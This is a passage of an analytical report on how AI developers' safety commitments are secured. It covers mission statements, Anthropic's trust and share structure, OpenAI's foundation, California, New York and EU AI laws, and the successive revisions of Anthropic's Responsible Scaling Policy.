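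Other results depended on which adjustment was used. Return on sales was higher and union membership lower where employees thought managers kept their word, but both links were statistically significant only with the second adjustment. The link with the number of job applicants was negative with one adjustment and positive with the other.

These findings weaken the case for mission statements. Publishing a value takes almost no effort, so honest and dishonest companies both do it, and a reader learns little about which companies are honest. In an earlier draft, Guiso and colleagues reported that the values companies advertised were unrelated to those their employees, or even their managers, held. They could not test directly whether advertising a value attracts staff who share it, which is one of the main benefits a mission is supposed to have.

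The same findings support the other half of the view, that the people matter. Companies were worth more where staff saw managers keep their word. The study cannot show that integrity caused the success, as its authors acknowledge. Prosperous companies may find it easier to keep their promises. All the companies in the survey had also applied to be named good employers, so they were not typical. The outcomes were mostly commercial, and employees might be right to trust that their managers are sincere about safety even if those managers are badly mistaken about what their models can do.

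The study's findings on whether integrity lasts are less encouraging. Publicly traded companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. Guiso and colleagues suggest that share prices are slow to reflect the value of integrity, and that chief executives find it harder to be believed when they have to address shareholders and staff at once. Only two companies in the survey had scores from both before and after going public. One score fell sharply and the other rose a little. Two companies prove very little, but the researchers noted that integrity can evidently change fast.

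Burton and O'Reilly offer some evidence that leaders' stated values matter, at least in small companies. In their sample of Silicon Valley start-ups, those whose leaders professed a strong commitment to employees were less likely to fail and more likely to go public. The same was true of start-ups with matching personnel practices, such as careful hiring and investment in training, and the values and practices tended to increase each other's benefit. They argue that employees interpret a practice by the motive they see behind it, so the same grant of stock options can look like generosity or like an attempt to stop people leaving.

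Start-up staff often know their leaders personally and can judge whether they mean what they say. This might explain why start-ups' stated values predicted more than those on the websites of huge corporations. Safety procedures may also depend on whether staff believe their leaders are sincere. Testers who think the chief executive wants to know about dangers will probably look harder for them than testers who think the test is for show, even if both groups follow the same instructions.

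### The uses and dangers of vagueness

Critics of stated missions argue that leaders can change what a mission means without changing its wording. OpenAI wrote in its Charter, alongside the promise to stop competing, that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AI affects society. A manager who wants to go faster and a colleague who wants to stop can therefore both quote the Charter without misreading it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) explained OpenAI's purchases of huge amounts of computing power by its belief in universal prosperity. Someone equally devoted to the benefit of all humanity could have opposed those purchases as reckless.

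The usual reply is that a mission survives because it is vague. In 2018, for example, OpenAI was publishing most of its AI research, but its Charter said that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less. Had OpenAI promised to publish everything, it might later have had to choose between breaking its word and releasing something dangerous. A broad mission can also unite staff who disagree about how dangerous AI is, and guide decisions about technology that its writers never imagined.

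This is a better defence of a broad aim than of vague promises made in its name. OpenAI's aim of benefiting all of humanity appears in both the Charter and the 2026 principles, while the much more specific promise to assist a rival appears only in the Charter. We learn little about OpenAI's conduct from the aim's survival, since the company could cite it whether it helped a rival or raced against one. If the promise to assist had been less definite, reporters could not have shown that it was gone.

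A broad aim therefore needs people who will interpret it honestly and are hard for the company to ignore. Selznick would have given them a protected position in the organisation from the start. The Charter created no such position, so an employee who disagreed with the chief executive about what it meant would have had to win the argument without support from the text.

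## The case for legal control and enforceable duties

An employee who quotes the mission or a safety officer who cites a written procedure can still lose the argument with a chief executive. People who favour legal control conclude that a promise lasts only if those who want to break it lack the power to do so. Even managers who made a promise sincerely need someone else who can hold them to it.

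Gadinis (2026) wrote of Anthropic in *Berkeley Law professor* that a mission "needs machinery". In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), he gives the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him unfit to run a public forum. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto had no legal force.

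A company can protect its promises by giving control of its board to people who don't profit from its sales, and a legislature can protect them by penalising companies that break their promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this kind of board control, and they now also face laws that penalise broken promises.

### How Anthropic's trust controls the board

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty permits restraint but does little to require it, because the directors decide how to strike the balance and only shareholders can sue over it. To sue, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Someone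 harmed by a model would need other grounds for a lawsuit.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger defender of the company's purpose. It holds a single share, called Class T, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

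*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's 2026 securities filing rules out the trustees running the company. If they thought a model too dangerous to release, they could advise the directors or replace up to four of them, and the new majority could then overrule the chief executive. That might work over several months but would be clumsy in the week before a launch. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

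The trustees also have to use their power. In October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. During those months the Trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board but had not done so.

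In November 2026 Anthropic first sold shares to the public, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file with the US securities regulator before the sale, describes another special share, Class F. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds this share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Outside investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, however many ordinary shares they buy, and they have no vote on the directors the Trust chooses.

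Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share disappears if the number of founders at Anthropic stays below three for 90 days, while the Class T share has no expiry date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. When Anthropic filed, the trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty.

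### Who can change the Trust's powers

Anthropic has always left shareholders a way around its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The details were secret for years. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

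The Trust's security depends on both Anthropic's charter and the Trust's own founding agreement. Under the charter in force in October 2026, nobody could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one unless the Trust agreed, and loops found no provision that let shareholders override it. But whoever can amend the founding agreement can change what the trustees may do without changing the share. loops inferred that any means of dissolving the Trust must be in this agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

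Anthropic released the agreement with its securities filing later that month. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive a separate class of share that carries votes only on limited matters. Any change to the structure needs substantial agreement among several parties, according to Stokel-Walker, so it would probably be slow and hard to hide.

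The Trust is therefore better protected from outside investors than from the people who run the company. This protection would help more if shareholders pressed a reluctant management to release a dangerous model than if the founders themselves changed their minds and most of the staff agreed with them.

Few outsiders could go to court to defend the Trust. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake until the case ends. The only others who can enforce it are the voting trustees, Anthropic itself and the founders' company. If all of them chose to ignore a term, neither an ordinary investor nor a member of the public could use the agreement to stop them.

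### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns for investors. In December 2024 it proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, examined the plan. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court to protect charitable assets. In May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

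OpenAI completed the reorganisation, which it called a recapitalisation, in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation and its investors received ordinary shares without a cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares but appoints and can remove every director of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that this protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

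The attorneys general obtained several safety conditions in return for not objecting. The foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. When the directors of the business decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the general duty of Anthropic's directors, who balance the two.

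The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and attends meetings of the business's board without being a member. Delaware also required that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair, not be directors of the business. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who observes the business's board but has no vote.

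A group of OpenAI staff assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision. The foundation can replace the directors of the business, who can replace the chief executive. Outside investors have no role in this process, although they and the employees together own most of the shares.

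The arrangement could weaken without anyone changing its rules. Many of the foundation's directors also serve on the board of the business, and Aprill thinks that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The conditions are also an agreement with elected officials, so although OpenAI must give Delaware notice of significant changes to its governance, a later attorney general could accept weaker terms or pay less attention. Aprill adds that companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether the committee was doing its job.

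### When controllers use their power

The usual objection to legal control is that owners and managers can renegotiate it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but took him back within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Even directors who control every vote depend on employees, investors and suppliers of computing power who can go elsewhere.

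The recapitalisation supports both sides. OpenAI's owners did renegotiate, and the cap on investors' returns was removed even though it was part of the company's legal structure. But the nonprofit kept control of the board, although OpenAI had proposed ending that control, and the safety committee gained written guarantees. Probably no one could have insisted on these terms if OpenAI's commitment to humanity had been only a statement on its website.

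Some critics have the opposite worry, that people who control a company without owning it can do great damage. The legal scholar Jesse Fried compared OpenAI's old structure to that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker (Fortune, 2026). Unilever had bought the brand but left an independent board in charge of its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in response. In Fried's view, the board could do as it liked, whatever the cost to Unilever, and nobody could easily remove its members. In 2022 Unilever got around the decision by selling the Israeli business to a local company, over the board's objections.

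Anthropic's provision for overruling its trustees is a sensible answer to Fried's worry, because trustees can be wrong about a model's dangers. But it necessarily makes the Trust less able to maintain its position when the trustees are right. Requiring agreement from several groups is a compromise between these risks, and nobody has yet seen it tested.

A right to stop a release is also of little use if the company cannot afford to stop. Sharma suggests that before each launch, boards should ask the finance chief to work out what a 90-day delay would do to cash, customer contracts and executives' pay. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, a commitment that directors chosen by a trust would also face.

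### What California's law requires

A statute, by contrast, leaves managers in control but penalises them for certain choices. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

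The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. Legislators did not specify where to set the thresholds or which safeguards should apply when a model reaches them.

A company violates the law if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious safety incident, makes a materially misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. If the company that promised four weeks of biosecurity tests had put that promise in its framework under this law, testing a model for two days would be illegal. If it had promised tests of "appropriate" length, a prosecutor would have to show that two days was inappropriate.

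In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had read the safeguards as applying only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Under SB 53 a court could reject that reading, which would have been final if the policy were purely voluntary.

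Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. This is very little for the largest developers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity and the disclosure of internal documents in court would probably worry its managers more than the fine. The state has at least shown that it will take a large developer to court, by suing OpenAI over its safeguards in November 2026.

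The law also forbids a company from retaliating against staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Those staff can sue if the company retaliates. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports.

A company may still change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could apparently weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish its justification several weeks later, a delay that Anthropic's voluntary policy does not allow.

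### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if its own policy allowed the release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace much of its text. The amended law leaves out the ban and closely follows California's, but it gives developers less time to report incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

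The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with a binding law, the EU's AI Act. The Act requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

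| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
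| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A 3% fine would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's recent rate of revenue. The Commission can also demand information, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Companies that had a model on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

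The American laws are more exposed to politics. Congress could override both with a federal statute, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies can try to renegotiate their legal duties by lobbying for such changes, but this takes much longer than changing a company policy at a board meeting, and it gives rivals, voters and legislators a chance to object.

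### Which document the law binds

SB 53 may not make Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) legally binding. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and described the RSP as a voluntary policy that might go beyond the law or differ from it. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic can depart from the RSP without breaking its duty to follow its framework. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its firm promise to pause, and did not prevent the change.

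It is reasonable to separate the documents, because lawyers will want to remove anything ambitious or experimental from a text that the attorney general can enforce, and a second document still lets the company tell the public what it hopes to do. But the public may give the company credit for the second document even though the state enforces only the first.

The separation may not be complete. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a prosecutor could argue that the RSP is one, whatever Anthropic calls it. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a large developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could face a penalty for falsely announcing that it had carried out a review under the RSP, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban would not apply if Anthropic openly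 announced that it would stop carrying out such reviews.

Securities law has a similar effect now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, since investors can sue over false statements in the documents used to sell the shares. Anthropic has worded its disclosures carefully. According to Sharma, it describes release decisions in its filing as case by case and says that its assessments "may" lead it to delay or restrict a model. Those statements would be true even if it released every model on schedule.

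### Do enforceable promises become modest ones?

A legal duty for companies to follow their own policies seems to reward those that promise little. A developer that commits to four weeks of testing by outside experts can break the law in several ways, while one that promises to "consider appropriate testing" can hardly break it. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to make its commitment as vague as the second's.

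Supporters reply that a company has to publish its framework and address all ten topics, so customers, journalists and rivals can see when it has promised little. Weakening the framework later also requires a public justification, which gives a company some reason to keep any strict clauses it has written. Before SB 53, a developer could publish an excellent policy and ignore it without legal consequences. These are good reasons to prefer the law to no law, but companies still have an incentive to start with a modest framework.

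Europe's approach partly removes it. Under the Code, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead with a model only if the model meets them. It must also send its framework and its reports on individual models to the Commission's AI Office. Because the AI Act itself requires companies to reduce systemic risk, officials can object that the criteria are too lax. They need enough technical skill to win that argument with the company that built the model, and they have been able to impose fines only since August.

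## The case for commitments that can be revised

A trust or a law can hold a company to its promise even if the promise is unwise. Anyone who writes a promise about future AI models has to guess what the models will be able to do, which safeguards will exist by then and how rivals will behave. Supporters of revisable commitments conclude that a company should keep its aim and change the terms as it learns. They also think it is a mistake for one company to bind itself when its competitors do not.

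Supporters of revisable commitments mainly cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept the aim of limiting catastrophic risk but gave up the policy's best-known promise.

### How the promise changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay releases whenever its models got ahead of its safety procedures. It made an exception for competition only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example, according to GovAI, was a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary rival with weaker safeguards would not have fitted that description.

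Anthropic widened this competitor clause in version 2, in October 2024. The company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections, reasoning that it would then add little to the existing danger. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy at the front as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

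Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the general promise with promises for particular situations. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It will also try to match any much better safeguard that a competitor introduces at a similar cost, but will not necessarily delay to do so. Neither promise to delay applies in the case Anthropic worries about most, a close race in which one rival is careless.

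Mowshowitz (2026) also points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that under version 2 Anthropic could relax its safeguards only after a rival had reached a threshold or come close, whereas under version 3 it can be the first to cross the threshold.

| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024–25) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause clause | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay only with a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards |
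| Competitor clause | Extreme emergency only | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Competitors' conduct decides whether a promise to delay applies |
| Security of model weights | Detailed ASL-3 standard, later levels largely blank | ASL-3, with a vaguer ASL-4 standard for later thresholds | ASL-3, with protection against states as a recommendation to the industry |
| Threshold for automating AI research | None | Two from March 2025: doing an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically speeding up progress | One: doubling the pace of progress |

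Version 3 of Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic moved the security needed to stop states from stealing model weights (roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation) to the industry column. The old policy also required a written "affirmative case" that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of any model able to do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic now recommends a similar argument to all developers, at a higher threshold, but does not promise to produce one itself.

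### What Anthropic offered in return

Anthropic added two kinds of document, the Risk Report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. A Risk Report must cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research autonomously. Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are equally dangerous. If it cites those rivals to justify going ahead, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. GovAI knew of no other leading developer that explained such decisions in a structured way.

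The Roadmap's goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. By April, Anthropic had reached two of them, including the launch of several unconventional security research projects, and had set more detailed goals for those projects. In October it met another goal, due in January 2027, of outdoing its public reward programme at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic had said in February that it had only "moderate confidence" of reaching this goal, so the early finish does not necessarily mean the target was easy.

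Anthropic also promised an outside review of a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge the conclusions. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report and comment publicly on its reasoning and on whether the redactions were justified.

Karnofsky explained that the threshold was high because hardly anyone had experience of such reviews, and few organisations were both expert and independent enough to do them. If a reviewer misjudged a company's confidential information, the company would also find it hard to respond in public. He expected the promise of later reviews to push Anthropic to practise early.

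### Why Anthropic gave up the old promise

Anthropic's main argument concerns what it calls a collective action problem. It can be set out in four steps:

1. The danger to the public depends on every leading developer's models.
2. If Anthropic paused and its rivals did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
3. Anthropic would then lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and much of its influence.
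4. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe, so Anthropic should not promise one in advance.

The strength of this argument depends on how close the rivals are and how much good Anthropic does by staying ahead. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation had not yet arisen. The argument also assumes that a company's carefulness is fixed, but a company becomes less careful by speeding up to keep pace with a careless rival.

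A pause might also change what others do. GovAI's analysts thought that a company willing to put itself at a disadvantage by pausing would show that it took the danger seriously, and that this could move others to act. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought that a company that stopped alone while the evidence of danger remained ambiguous would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepted that a lone pause might be right in some future circumstances but doubted that anyone could specify them now.

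A second argument is that rigid commitments can discourage honest assessments. If a company must halt its work once it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, and the tests leave room for judgment, the people deciding have a strong reason to find that the model has not crossed it. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" of this kind, although he thought Anthropic had made no unreasonable decisions. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job. It admitted that that ability was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

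The same pressure can also justify outside judges instead of weaker consequences. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher blames letting companies write their own rules and judge whether they have followed them. If someone else decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, the company could keep a strict rule without being tempted to misreport its own results.

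The last argument is that impossible targets distort the work. Anthropic's staff had lost urgency in preparing for ASL-4 because they saw no way to be ready in time. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. To show how hard the higher levels were to meet, it cited RAND's statement that RAND's top security level, level 5, is "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic moved to the industry column was roughly RAND's level 4. The claim that Anthropic could not have reached level 4 without stopping or drastically slowing its work rests mainly on Karnofsky's judgment.

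### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics fundamentally object that people who can cancel a promise whenever they like have not really made one. Mowshowitz collected evidence that Anthropic's staff had presented the old policy as much more than a statement of current plans. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

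Critics say that people relied on these assurances when deciding whether to work for Anthropic, support it or stop criticising it. Some felt this had happened before. Ruben Bloom, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that Anthropic employees had reassured him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI, and that when this no longer held, they pointed to the RSP instead.

Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the policy's lines were, not promising that they would never move. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. He also disputes that Anthropic could change the policy at will, since he began pressing for the revision in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. The difficulty was real, but it was all inside the company, and the people who had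 relied on the policy had no formal say.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the RSP, and it followed its own procedure when it did. But it had also called the policy a public commitment, and its employees had rebuked people who doubted it, so Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense of the word.

Several of the harshest critics think Anthropic was not wrong to change its policy. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz knew of almost nobody who wanted Anthropic to carry out a senseless pause just because it had promised one. He thanked the company for admitting the change before a model made it unavoidable, but argued that it should still lose trust. Otherwise a company could gain from making a promise it can't keep and lose nothing by dropping it.

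Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not fund a company whose safety promises reduced their returns. As Gallagher observes, their prediction looks prescient. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make one-sided commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". But he cited competitors, and the public record does not show that investors demanded the change. Anthropic also gave up only part of the policy and kept the safeguards it had already built at considerable cost.

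### Why GovAI's analysts came round

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were at first rather negative about version 3 because they thought Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause clause. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts attention from the public and perhaps regulators. Williams and Freund did not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic admitted that the danger was too high and explained why it was going ahead.

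Williams and Freund became more positive after comparing the new policy with what Anthropic would probably have done under the old one. They had never thought a pause likely. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, by its own account it would have lost its influence. It could instead have kept the promise and used the competitor clause when the time came, but then it would have been tempted to understate how much danger its own models added. Williams and Freund preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They also valued the Roadmap's concrete goals, because these replaced ASL-4 standards that Anthropic had never properly defined.

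This reasoning depends on the forecast that Anthropic would not have paused. Someone who gave the old promise even a modest chance of working would have more reason to regret losing it. Williams and Freund had reservations too, including that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses most of what to redact. They thought that, without giving up much, it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above some level of ability. They also worried that other companies would cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return.

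They added that if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on the speed of AI development, which would also apply to Anthropic's rivals. He still opposed a general pause.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it clarified the threshold for automated AI research (version 3.1) and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over outside reviews (version 3.2). In May it redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (version 3.3), and in July it revised the research threshold again (version 3.4).

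The May change made the weapons threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another. In February, the threshold covered models that could significantly help to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) extends it to weapons about as destructive as the pandemic, but covers only models that could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

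A model meets the research threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, so two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

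In July Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach by adding that it would not be met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect when AI improvement becomes self-reinforcing, and that steady progress would not be a sign of that.

On 2 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. It also disclosed that it had once noticed such an acceleration only after it occurred, and that it might rewrite the policy, according to the daily news briefing *Anthropic* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026). Eight days later it announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". Anthropic did not think that its newest released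 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold by itself, but it was uncertain.

This is what we would expect if Karnofsky's argument about honesty is right. Version 3 let Anthropic make the announcement and carry on, whereas under version 2 the corresponding announcement would have required a pause or a drastic slowdown. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares, so it could have faced lawsuits for hiding the news, and some investors may have welcomed a sign of rapid progress.

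In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the outside evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Removing the penalty may have made Anthropic more willing to acknowledge a crossing, but not quick to do so.

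The announcement may not trigger the mandatory outside review, because that duty applies only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had not identified such a model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of outside reviews. The evaluators saw extensive private data and published their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster, so readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

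At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy did not require this. Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. A brief pause would probably not meet that condition.

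### Telling revision from retreat

A company revising a promise for good reasons and a company backing out of one may publish very similar documents. To tell them apart, it helps to ask how much notice the company gave, what reasons it stated, who approved the change and whether any existing safeguard became weaker.

Anthropic changed its pause clause before it had declared any model dangerous enough to trigger a pause, so it did not make the change to allow a particular launch. However, it published version 3.0 only on the day the policy took effect, as its rules allow, which gave outsiders no chance to object. The timing of an earlier amendment looks worse. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed the standard so that its security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic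 explained that few employees could steal a model and that misuse through jailbreaks was more likely. This may well be right, but a company about to miss its own standard would have had reason to make the same change.

Anthropic explained the February rewrite at length and admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. But GovAI noted that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explaining why.

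The approval of amendments is the weakest point. The chief executive helps draft amendments to the rules that limit his own plans, and the Trust still has no veto.

The February rewrite left the ASL-3 protections in place, but Anthropic later narrowed one of its internal checks. In version 3.0 it had promised to show the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version was misleading. Since July it has had to show the complete report to only 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. In the same update it promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

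Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy as current on 2 December. It has warned investors that it might rewrite the policy again, which would change the rules for a threshold it has already met.

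## Which commitments survived in writing and which were kept

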